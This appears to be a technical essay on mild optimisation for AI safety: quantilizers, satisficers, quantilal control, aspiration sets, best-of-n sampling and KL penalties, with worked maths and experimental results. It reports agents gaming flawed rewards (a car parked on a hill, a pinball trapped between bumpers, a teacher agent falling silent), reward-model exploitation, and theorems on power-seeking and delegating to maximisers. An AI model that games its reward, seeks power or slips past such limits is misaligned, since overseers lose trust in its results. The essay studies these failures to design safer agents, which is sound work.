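MIRI gives the example of an AI system that has to cure cancer. The system could perversely reduce cancer rates by increasing the rate of some other terminal illness. MIRI replies that it will be less likely to do this if such a strategy is improbable under the base distribution. That is true, but an actual cure is also very improbable as a sample of human behaviour. The protection depends on the cure being more probable than the harmful strategy, and it isn't obvious that it is. Even if nearly all ordinary behaviour is harmless, most of it also does nothing about cancer, so the risk depends on the share of harmful plans among those that lower the cancer rate.

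Taylor's idea of "targeted impact" is a possible solution. MIRI describes it as requiring low impact within a restricted domain but not overall, so that the designers might get much of the benefit of maximisation without a proportional increase in harm. Suppose an AI system designs a drug. The designers want the drug to be extraordinary, but everything else the system does, such as using computers and dealing with staff, to remain ordinary.

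A simple way to express this is to split each action into x, the design that the system delivers, and y, everything else it does. The designers let the system search freely over x but cap the probability of each y at 1/q times its base probability. By the same proof as before, the expected value of any hidden harm that depends only on y grows by at most a factor of 1/q. The system can therefore look for a drug that no human chemist would find, while still having at most a small chance of, say, breaking into another laboratory's computers to get the data.

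However, this gives no protection against harms that come through the design. The drug could have a side effect that appears only after ten years, and a free search over x is the kind of optimisation that quantilizers were meant to avoid. It may also be hard to separate x from y, because a system could use the written design to influence the staff who read it without doing anything unusual elsewhere. Targeted impact seems most useful when people can check the product thoroughly before they use it, as with a mathematical proof, and much less useful when the main danger is the product's own effects.

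### Delegating to a maximiser

Quantilizers grew out of satisficing, which Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, trace to a 1956 paper by Herbert Simon. A satisficer looks for an option that is good enough, not necessarily the best. In Turner and Tadepalli's formal version, it picks uniformly at random among the options whose expected utility reaches a threshold t.

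As the pink-car example illustrated, a satisficer might build a maximiser. According to MIRI, Taylor replied that a quantilizer can avoid this. Maximising may be a good way to satisfice, but it is not necessarily a good way to quantilize, because quantilizing also depends on how unusual a plan is. If one person in a million would respond to the task by launching a maximiser, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so at most once in 10,000 tries, even if this plan had the highest score.

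The reply depends on delegation staying rare. Where people routinely hand work to AI agents, a distribution of human-like actions will often include doing so, and a quantilizer that passes its job to a much stronger system is then doing nothing unusual. The designer could remove such actions from the base distribution, but would have to list every form of delegation in advance, and quantilizers were meant to make such lists unnecessary.

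### Counting the bits of selection

Another criticism is that a quantilizer is just a restricted maximiser. The LessWrong page lists a 2021 argument that a quantilizer is equivalent to an optimiser with a bounded amount of output.

In this argument, a strategy is drawn from the base distribution by tossing a coin for each bit of a computer program and following the strategy that the program describes. A strategy with an n-bit description then has a base probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. If q = 2⁻ⁿ, the top fraction q can contain only the best n-bit strategy and others that score at least as well, so the quantilizer does at least as well as a maximiser limited to n-bit descriptions.

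Conversely, a maximiser with slightly more than n bits of output can name a strategy at least as good as the ones the quantilizer draws from. A pseudo-random number generator can produce a long list of strategies drawn from the base distribution. About one in every 2ⁿ belongs to the top fraction 2⁻ⁿ, so the first of these probably appears within a few multiples of 2ⁿ places, and the maximiser needs only slightly more than n bits to give its position. The two agents are therefore equally capable, up to a constant number of extra bits. The argument's author concludes that quantilizers fail, because MIRI had already considered controlling AI by restricting its output and was not satisfied with the idea.

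The mathematics seems sound in outline, but the conclusion is too strong. It is convincing when the base distribution is random programs, because useful behaviour might take hundreds of bits to specify, and that may be enough to specify something dangerous. When the base distribution is human behaviour, the trusted model supplies most of the information. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 adds less than seven bits, roughly enough to pick one of a hundred things a person might have done. The argument is useful mainly as another way to see that safety depends on the base distribution, and log₂(1/q) measures how far the agent's own search can move its behaviour away from that distribution.

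### Power-seeking

Turner and Tadepalli proved that a quantilizer's mildness does not always remove its reason to seek power, in the sense of staying active and keeping its options open. In their simplest illustration, from the video game Pac-Man, a ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, while if he goes right he can reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes, and a maximiser stays alive under four of them, because two of the three outcomes require survival.

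A quantilizer whose base distribution gives each outcome a probability of one third behaves similarly. With q = 1/3, it always takes the best outcome, as the maximiser does. With q = 2/3, it picks at random between the best two, so it survives for certain under two of the six assignments and with probability one half under the other four. With q = 1, it ignores the utilities and survives with probability two thirds under all six.

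The general theorem concerns a set of outcomes, B, that contains n copies of a smaller set, A. Any utility function can be rearranged by changing which outcome gets which utility. Among all the rearrangements, those that make the agent more likely to choose from B than from A outnumber those that do the opposite by at least n to one. Since an agent with more power can reach more outcomes, the sets that require power tend to be larger. The theorem covers quantilizers, maximisers, satisficers and agents that try to minimise utility.

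For quantilizers, however, Turner and Tadepalli prove it only with a uniform base distribution, in which every option is equally likely. This restriction matters because a uniform distribution gives more weight to whichever side has more outcomes, so the agent favours survival even when q = 1 and it does no optimisation. A distribution of human behaviour does not weight options by counting them. If people very rarely respond to a task by seizing control of resources, Taylor's bound still applies and the quantilizer will rarely do so either. But people commonly earn money, make allies and keep their options open, and a quantilizer could do these things up to 1/q times as often as people do.

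A count over all possible utility functions is also a poor guide to the ones that designers will use. Turner and Tadepalli state that their results do not prove that anyone will build misaligned agents that seek power. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad goes further and argues that such theorems do not establish a claim strong enough to support the case for existential risk.

Jobst Heitzig, whose project on AI that "satisfies without overdoing it" appears on the LessWrong page, accepts that the power-seeking argument applies to quantilizers and satisficers. He doubts that it applies to every method based on expected utility, because he saw no formal proof in an earlier post by Turner and suspected the argument assumes a uniform random choice. The 2022 paper gives a proof for any rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities, including rules that favour better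 options without always taking the best.

That theorem does not cover Heitzig's own approach, because his agent would not choose at random. It would first find the plans that meet a moderate goal and then choose among them by explicit safety criteria, such as how much power each plan gives it. Two plans with the same expected utility could therefore be treated very differently. Heitzig prefers this to a uniform random choice because unsafe plans may be too common for a random choice to avoid, and because drawing from all the adequate policies may take too much computation in a complex environment. His criteria would take over much of the role of the base distribution in Taylor's proposal, and they would need a reliable measure of power or impact.

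## Quantilizers in games and over many steps

Taylor's guarantee applies to a single choice from a distribution the designer knows exactly. Carey tested quantilizers in three simple games, where each agent made many moves and had only a sample of human play to learn from.

### Three games with a flawed score

In each game, the agent's score differed from what the designer wanted:

| Game | The agent's score | True utility | Human games |
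|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley to the finish | How far to the right the car is at each step | Minus one point per step | 901 |
| Hopper: make a one-legged robot move forward | Average forward lean at the ankle | Steps survived plus distance covered | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Points, minus a penalty for time the ball spends between two bumpers | 380 |

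To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the human games by the flawed score, kept the top fraction q (0.5, 0.25, 0.1 or 0.01) and trained a neural network to imitate their moves. An imitator learned from all the games, and a reinforcement learner tried to maximise the flawed score.

All three reinforcement learners exploited the flaw. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish. The hopper leaned forward and fell over. The pinball player trapped the ball between the bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely.

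The quantilizers achieved higher true utility than the reinforcement learners in every game. Imitation is a harder baseline to beat because an imitator ignores the flawed score and so cannot be misled by it. Only the Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator. Larger values of q made little difference in Hopper, and in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey's claim in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines is too generous.

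Quantilizers succeeded in Hopper because leaning forward went together with moving well in the human games, so the games with the most lean were also better than average. The top 1% contained about 38 games in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Pinball. Nine or four games may be too few for a network to learn from, although this would not explain the weak results at q = 0.5.

### Why Pinball should have gone best

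Carey's theory writes true utility as the score plus an unscored part, which may be positive or negative. Suppose that the unscored part averages at least −k under the base distribution, and that it never exceeds c for any action. Then a quantilizer satisfies

expected true utility ≥ expected score − k/q − ((1 − q)/q) · c.

Taylor's original setting has c = 0, which leaves only the k/q term. In the vase example, this guarantees the quantilizer with q = 0.5 a true utility of 87.3 − 5 = 82.3, compared with 81.15 for the imitator.

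Suppose a route might also do up to three points of hidden good, perhaps because the robot shuts an open window on the way. Because hidden benefits can mask larger harms, the quantilizer's guarantee falls to 79.3, which is worse than imitation's. With these numbers, imitation has the better guarantee once c exceeds 1.15, so even a small possible benefit can cancel the quantilizer's advantage.

When only the harms are limited, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or maximisation. In the vase example, a maximiser is guaranteed at least 90 points minus the largest possible harm, which beats the imitator's 81.15 only if no harm can exceed 8.85 points. Breaking a vase does 50 points of harm, so imitation gives the better guarantee.

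Of the three games, only Pinball fits Taylor's setting, because the penalty for trapping the ball can only lower the true utility. In Mountain Car and Hopper, the true utility of a playthrough could exceed its flawed score by any amount, so the quantilizers had no guarantee. The theory therefore favoured Pinball, but the quantilizers did better in the other two games.

This is consistent with the theorem, which gives a lower limit for an ideal quantilizer but does not guarantee that it will beat imitation in every game. Carey also points out that the agents had only a sample from the base distribution and that the networks only approximated the quantilizer. The approximation seems to have been poor in Pinball, where lowering q did not clearly raise even the flawed score. The experiments are better evidence about how hard it is to build a quantilizer from a few hundred demonstrations than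 about how useful one would be.

### Five choices in a row

Carey ranked whole games. An agent could instead quantilize each move separately, but the limit on harm may then multiply with each move. MIRI acknowledges this weakness.

Suppose a harmful plan has five steps, and at each step a person would take the harmful option one time in ten. A person then completes the plan once in 100,000 attempts. If the harmful option has the highest score at every step, an agent that quantilizes each step with q = 0.1 always takes it, so it always completes the plan, and the risk is 100,000 times the human rate. An agent that instead quantilizes over complete five-step plans, also with q = 0.1, selects this plan at most once in 10,000 attempts, or ten times the human rate.

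The designer could keep the overall factor at ten by using a larger q at each step, about 0.63 for five steps or 0.977 for 100 steps. With 100 steps, the agent could discard only the worst 2.3% of its options each time, so its behavior would be close to imitation.

Quantilizing the whole plan also lowers the expected score. Suppose that each of 100 steps adds an independent amount to the score, with a standard deviation of one point. Complete plans then have a standard deviation of ten points, and the top 10% of them average about 17.5 points above the mean. Taking the top 10% at every step would gain about 175 points, ten times as much, but with a looser limit on harm.

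Quantilizing over whole plans is also harder to compute. With ten options at each step, there are 100,000 five-step plans and 10¹⁰⁰ plans of 100 steps. The agent can sample complete plans from a trusted model instead of listing them all, but it must still predict how the world will respond to each plan it samples.

The multiplication is a worst case. Taylor also considered a series of independent choices whose harms add up. If the robot with q = 0.5 makes five separate deliveries, the expected number of broken vases doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, the same factor as for a single delivery. The danger comes from harms that require a combination of several unusual steps.

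### Choosing among states

An agent can avoid ranking plans by choosing a destination instead. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states. In one example, a household robot's reward sensor shorts out under the shower and then shows the highest possible reading.

Their simplest quantilizing agent explores until it has visited every state. It then randomly picks one of the states whose observed reward is at least δ, goes there and stays. It needs no record of human behaviour, but its protection relies on the assumption that good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

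All rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that at most m of the N states are corrupt, and that for every threshold δ, no more than a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. At least half the states are then worth 0.5 or more, and at least a tenth are worth 0.9 or more. So at least (1 − δ)N states pass the threshold, and at most m of these are corrupt. Even if the corrupt ones are worth nothing, the agent's expected true reward per step is eventually at least

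δ · (1 − m / ((1 − δ)N)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(m/N), which guarantees (1 − √(m/N))². If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the agent gets at least 0.94, which is within about 0.06 of the best possible result. The guarantee falls to 0.81 with 1% corrupt and to 0.47 with 10%.

Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximises observed reward may get almost no true reward. An agent that treats observed reward only as evidence of true reward may also get almost none, because it has no way to find out whether the state that looks best is corrupt.

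It matters whether an agent randomizes over actions, policies or states. If 99 actions lead to one corrupt state and a single action leads to one good state, an agent that chooses randomly among actions will nearly always end up in the corrupt state. An agent that chooses randomly between the two states has an even chance of ending up in the good one. Choosing randomly among high-scoring policies has the same defect as choosing among actions, because most of those policies may be different routes to one corrupt state.

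Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 25 squares. The grid had one corrupt square, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal squares, each with a true reward of 0.9. The other squares were worth 0.1. They compared the quantilizing agent with two versions of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, in 100 runs of a million steps each. The table gives the average true reward. The last row gives the result an agent would get by choosing each goal square and the corrupt square equally often.

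| Agent | One goal | Two goals | Four goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning with softmax (more random) | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Even draw | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

With two or four goals, the quantilizer did about as well as an even draw and far better than Q-learning. With one goal it did worse than an even draw, and at δ = 0.8 it was barely ahead of the softmax version. Results also varied widely between runs, as expected for an agent that picks a square and stays on it. The experiment illustrates the method but doesn't test the bound, because the grid has far fewer rewarding squares than the theorem assumes.

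A corrupt square in this model is worthless but not harmful. An agent that chooses at random between it and four goal squares picks it one time in five, which would be unacceptable if it stood for a burning house. The agent also has to visit every state before it chooses, and the theorem assumes that none of them is a trap. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can rarely earn reward by staying in one place. They define a general version that covers other cases, but its guarantee may be much weaker, and it needs too much data and computation for practical use.

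### Limiting time in each state

Quantilal control, an approach by the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy, keeps Taylor's idea of a trusted reference. It compares how much time the agent and a trusted policy spend in each state (Kosoy, *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, 2018).

Let Z_π(s) be the share of its time that the agent spends in state s under policy π, counting later steps for less. Let Z_σ(s) be the same share under the trusted policy σ. Each state may carry a hidden penalty, which is never negative and which averages at most η per step under σ. The agent doesn't know where the penalties are, so it plans for the worst case, in which all of the penalty falls on the state that it overuses most. It therefore maximises

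expected reward − η · max over s of Z_π(s) / Z_σ(s).

Suppose η is 0.5 and people spend 2% of their time in a storeroom. If an agent's fastest routine puts it there 30% of the time, the ratio of the agent's share of time to people's is 15, and the hidden cost could be 7.5 points per step. A slower routine earns three points less but lowers the largest ratio to 4, which makes the worst-case cost two points. The agent prefers the slower routine because it reduces the possible harm by 5.5 points and the reward by only three.

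Because the ratio covers the whole run, it does not multiply from step to step. The best policy can also be computed in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem's description. Kosoy turns the problem into a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. The unknowns are the share of time that the agent spends taking each action in each state, plus the guaranteed value to be maximised. With 1,000 states and ten actions there are 10,001 unknowns, whereas there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign one action to each state. Kosoy had earlier shown how to approximate the best policy, and the linear program finds it exactly.

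This efficiency depends on the penalty being a sum over time of harms that each depend only on the current state. The five-step plan may break this assumption, because steps that are harmless individually could cause damage in combination. To fix this, a designer could make the state include everything the agent has done so far. But five steps with ten options each produce 100,000 possible histories, and every further step multiplies that number by ten. The algorithm would still take polynomial time in the number of states, but the number of states would grow exponentially with the length of the plan.

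Quantilal control also needs an accurate model of the environment and of how often the trusted policy visits each state. The agent must stay out of any state that the trusted policy never visits. This is a sensible precaution, but it rules out new ways of doing the task that pass through those states.

### Aiming for a range

Heitzig's agents choose among adequate plans by explicit safety criteria and have no score to maximise. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, including Heitzig, 2024), the user specifies a set of acceptable results, called an aspiration set. For example, the user might want ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The agent has to make the expected totals of fruit and money fall inside this set.

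With a single quantity, the agent can work without listing every plan. It first calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it can still reach from each state and after each action. It then chooses any action and, if that action can't meet the target, randomizes between it and another that balances it. Suppose the target is an expected total of 4. The agent would like to take action A, which allows expected totals from 0 to 3, while action B allows 5 to 8. It can toss a coin to choose between them, then aim for 3 after A or 5 after B. This gives an average of 4, and the agent carries the new target into the next step.

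Dima and colleagues prove that this procedure meets the aspiration in expectation if the agent starts with a suitable set of reference policies. Such a set exists whenever the aspiration is achievable. They assume that the agent has a correct model of a finite environment in which no state recurs. The computation per step grows in proportion to the number of actions and does not depend on the number of states. They could not prove how long it takes to find the reference policies. In random test environments, the number of attempts needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities in the aspiration, and they conjecture that this holds more widely.

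An agent that aims for at least a certain total begins as a satisficer. But its target range may shrink as it goes, until the top of the range is below the highest total still available. The agent then avoids maximising in situations where an ordinary satisficer might maximise.

An expected total is a weak target on its own because it allows outcomes to vary widely. An agent that must bring a room to 20 degrees on average could toss a coin to choose between 0 and 40 degrees. Dima and colleagues suggest that the agent use its freedom in choosing actions to keep the variance small. A user can also include probabilities in the aspiration, such as at least a 95% chance of delivering the box and at most a 1% chance of breaking the vase. The limit on breaking the vase protects it, but the user had to think of that risk in advance.

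For harms that nobody has listed, the agent has to rely on general safety criteria. One is "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given state if it tried or malfunctioned. If the agent could bring about any one of eight futures with certainty, the measure would be ln 8, or about 2.1. Avoiding states with high disordering potential might keep the agent away from positions of great power, though it could also discourage harmless flexibility. Another criterion is the KL divergence from a default policy, which measures how far the agent's choices depart from that policy. The agent could perhaps learn the default by watching people. This criterion makes the agent depend on trusted behaviour again, as a quantilizer does.

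Dima and colleagues advise against minimising any of these criteria outright, since that would bring back the hard optimisation they want to avoid. Their agent would instead give actions with better safety ratings a higher probability. The proof covers only the aspiration, and the reported experiments measure how quickly the algorithm finds its reference policies. Neither shows whether the criteria prevent side effects or make an agent safer.

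## Best-of-n sampling and KL penalties in language models

Developers of language models already keep optimisation close to a trusted distribution, though mostly for reasons unrelated to quantilizers. Their two main methods both start with a model that imitates human text and a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The reward model is the objective, and like other objectives it can be incomplete. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the original model and keeps the one with the highest reward. The other method trains the model to produce answers with higher reward, but subtracts a KL penalty for moving away from the original model.

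### Best-of-n as a rough quantilizer

Let π₀(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer y to some prompt. Best-of-n can return y only if y turns up among the n draws. Each draw is y with probability π₀(y), and the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. So

P(best-of-n returns y) ≤ n · π₀(y).

A quantilizer with q = 1/n puts the same cap on each action, so it has the same limit on expected hidden harm. The proof covers any rule that selects among n draws, even if an adversary makes the selection.

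The two methods still differ a little. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 always samples from the top 1% of answers. The best of 100 draws falls outside the top 1% about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and when it falls inside, it is skewed towards the highest scores.

KL divergence measures how far each method moves the model. For a new policy π, it is the sum of π(y) · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over all answers, measured in nats. The quantilizer makes every answer it keeps 1/q times as likely, so its divergence is ln(1/q), or 4.6 nats at q = 0.01. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.6 nats at n = 100.

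An invented example shows why a larger n is not always better. Suppose one answer in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model and gets the top score but is worth nothing. The reward model ranks all other answers correctly, and their true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| n | Chance of returning an exploit | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.90 |
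| 30 | 3.0% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |

Quality peaks at about n = 31. Beyond that, the extra exploits cost more than the better ranking gains.

### The KL penalty and the tilted policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model itself to earn reward. If developers maximised average reward alone, the ideal result would be a model that gives only its highest-scoring answer to each prompt, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the model may exploit the reward model's errors. Developers therefore usually maximise

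average reward − β · KL(π, π₀),

where β is the price of moving away from the original model. Written out in full, this is

Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β · ln(π(y)/π₀(y))] = −β · Σ π(y) · ln[π(y) / (π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β))].

The terms π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) do not add up to one. Dividing each by their sum, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective then equals β · ln Z − β · KL(π, π\*). The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π\*, the original model "tilted" towards high rewards. If one answer scores three points more than another, the tilt multiplies its probability relative to the other's by about 20 when β = 1 and by over three million when β = 0.2.

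An answer with probability zero stays at zero. However, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, language models usually give every token some probability, so a terrible answer is usually extremely unlikely rather than impossible.

This matters because KL divergence is an average and does not cap individual probabilities. Suppose the original model would take a disastrous action once in a billion tries. The trained model takes it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. The divergence is

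0.01 · ln(0.01/10⁻⁹) + 0.99 · ln(0.99/(1 − 10⁻⁹)) ≈ 0.15 nats.

The action has become ten million times more likely, yet the KL divergence is a small fraction of the 3.6 nats for best-of-100 sampling. Best-of-100 sampling could make the action at most 100 times more likely, while a policy allowed the full 3.6 nats could take it about 20% of the time.

The tilted policy would do this only if the action's reward were about 16β higher than that of ordinary answers. If all rewards lie within a range of width R, the tilt cannot multiply any probability by more than e^(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.2, that is a factor of about 150. Bounding the reward therefore gives a cap like the quantilizer's, and the KL penalty protects least when the reward model can make enormous errors.

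### How far to optimise

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall in true quality. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

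As the KL divergence from the original model increased, the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of that divergence, the gain in gold score was close to d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning, where a and b depend on the reward model. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training comparisons each reduced the decline in gold score.

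In these experiments, the KL penalty only had the effect of stopping training early. The gold score depended on how far the model had moved from its starting point, whatever the penalty, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be sensitive to their settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar effect, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be too high or too low for another.

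The study is four years old and used GPT-3 models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since worked out how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of data. In their model, the true rewards of answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that with M comparisons and a limit of K nats, no policy can improve on the original by more than

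σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Once K exceeds roughly ln(pM), further optimisation adds risk without raising the ceiling. More data raises the ceiling only slowly; with p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by about 37%.

The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak gain grew about as slowly as predicted for both best-of-n and the tilted policy. For the smallest reward model, growth proportional to ln M fitted about as well as growth proportional to the square root of ln M, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula.

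### Rare but enormous errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as true utility plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise.

If the chance of an error above t is t⁻³, an error above 1,000 has a probability of one in a billion. Raising that probability to 1% adds about ten points or more to the average reward and, as before, produces a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Errors above a million have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, and raising it to one in 100,000 also adds at least ten points, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. Shifting probability to even larger errors can produce the same false reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. This is not possible when errors follow a bell curve, because extreme errors are then so rare that the KL divergence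 rises instead.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward's error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the original model and no more true utility than it. They acknowledge that training may not find these policies. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty lets true utility grow without limit.

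To find out which case applies, they examined two open reward models. The rewards looked light-tailed on 16,000 answers from a language model, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that one of the reward models would overrate. Using the best example 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and future sources of reward might have heavier tails.

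Light tails do not explain the fall that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors were not independent of answer quality, because the features that a reward model wrongly rewards may also make an answer worse.

Heavy-tailed errors can also eliminate the benefit of stricter selection in quantilizers. If an agent picks at random among all answers above a reward threshold, these errors can bring its true utility back to the original average as the threshold rises. Taylor's bound still limits the harm for any given q.

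### When the original model is only an imitator

A model with a small KL divergence from the original model may still not resemble the people the original imitates. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers an ideal imitator that keeps every hypothesis consistent with the record of human actions and gives more weight to simpler ones.

One such hypothesis is that the person acts normally until some event happens and then maximises the reward. If the event has never happened, the record cannot refute this. The hypothesis loses weight only for its extra complexity, and its weight halves with each extra bit of description. With 20 extra bits, it keeps about a millionth of the weight of the normal hypothesis, and an agent can adopt the behaviour with a total KL divergence of about 14 nats over its lifetime. More data makes simple unprecedented events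 harder to find, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

In their experiment, an agent built on the language model Mixtral played a teacher and was rewarded when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward. Agents limited to 10 or 20 nats of KL divergence from the original model over a whole conversation learned to say little or nothing. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, after which the original model also assigned a high probability to continued silence. GPT-3.5-turbo chose the original model's conversations over those of the 10-nat agents about 85% of the time, and over those of the 20-nat agents about 89% of the time.

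Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would behave like this. The experiment supports the idea that simple, unhuman behaviour can require little KL divergence. It does not test the full theorem, because the silence was simple for reasons unrelated to maximising reward.

A similar problem can occur within a single response. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyses training that rewards a model when its final answer agrees with the majority of its own attempts. The KL penalty is summed over tokens, so the model incurs only a small penalty if it makes its final answers uniform and leaves the long reasoning before them almost unchanged.

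Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any hypothesis about the person that it still considers plausible. It asks the person for help with the remaining probability. If three plausible hypotheses give an action 5%, 1% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. As long as the true description of the person is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, so a KL limit measured from the imitator is at least as strict as one measured from the person. A quantilizer that used this imitator as its base distribution would avoid the same overestimates.

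The idea answers the objection in theory, and the requests for help become rarer over time. But nobody can compute the ideal version, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test.

### Choosing more cautiously among the samples

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, looked for ways to keep the benefit of best-of-n without the later fall. They prove that under common conditions, expected true quality either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the turning point. If r(u) is the average true quality of answers at percentile u of the reward model's ranking, the best n satisfies

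∫ r(u) · (1 + n · ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1.

In the example with one exploit per 1,000 answers, this gives n = 31. The algorithm needs a sample of answers with true scores, perhaps from a larger reward model that is too expensive for everyday use. An exploit too rare to appear in the sample would not affect the result.

HedgeTune can also tune two gentler forms of selection. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λr), so a larger λ favours high rewards more strongly. Best-of-Poisson draws one answer plus a Poisson-distributed number with mean μ, then picks the best. If developers replace the rewards with percentiles, the KL divergence of Best-of-Poisson is within 0.007 nats of the tilted policy's at the same average score. It therefore offers nearly the same trade-off as RLHF without retraining. It also makes no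 answer more than μ + 1 times as likely as before.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested the methods on 60,000 answers to one prompt, using a reward model they had deliberately made wrong for the top-scoring answers. When it was wrong about the top 5%, a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50. A more realistic test used 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each and small reward models trained on up to 80,000 comparisons, some with 25% of the labels wrong. Tuning found the peak in true reward when there was one. In some runs, the reward model was misleading throughout, and the original model was the best choice.

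Soft selection has worked less well in robotics. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports tests with 75 candidate actions in 60 cases. No single setting was best on both performance measures under every type of scoring error, and the paper describes the benefit as modest.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead lower the scores of unfamiliar answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. A large prediction error suggests that an answer is unusual and its reward unreliable, so they subtract a multiple of the error from the reward. They trained the network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and mixed reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct answers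 at the best n and then at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward minus unfamiliarity | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Familiarity only | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty reduces the damage from a large n. However, the best method on the two unfamiliar tasks did not use the reward, so much of the gain there seems to come from avoiding a bad reward model. Some may also come from formatting. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was wrong and lacked the required format.

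### Penalising where an agent ends up

Small changes can accumulate when an agent acts over many steps, unlike when a chatbot gives one reply to one prompt. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated diabetes controller whose objective overweights the cost of insulin. At each step, the controller gives only slightly less insulin than the original policy, so a penalty on differences in actions stays small, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise differences in how often the agent visits each state, or how often it takes each action in each state.

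They also replace KL with the χ² divergence, which is the average of π/π₀ under the new policy, minus one. It grows with the ratio itself, whereas KL grows only with the ratio's logarithm. The difference is large for the policies discussed above:

| Policy | Largest increase in any probability | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-100 | 100 times | 3.6 | 49 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 100 times | 4.6 | 99 |
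| Disastrous action raised from 10⁻⁹ to 1% | 10 million times | 0.15 | 100,000 |

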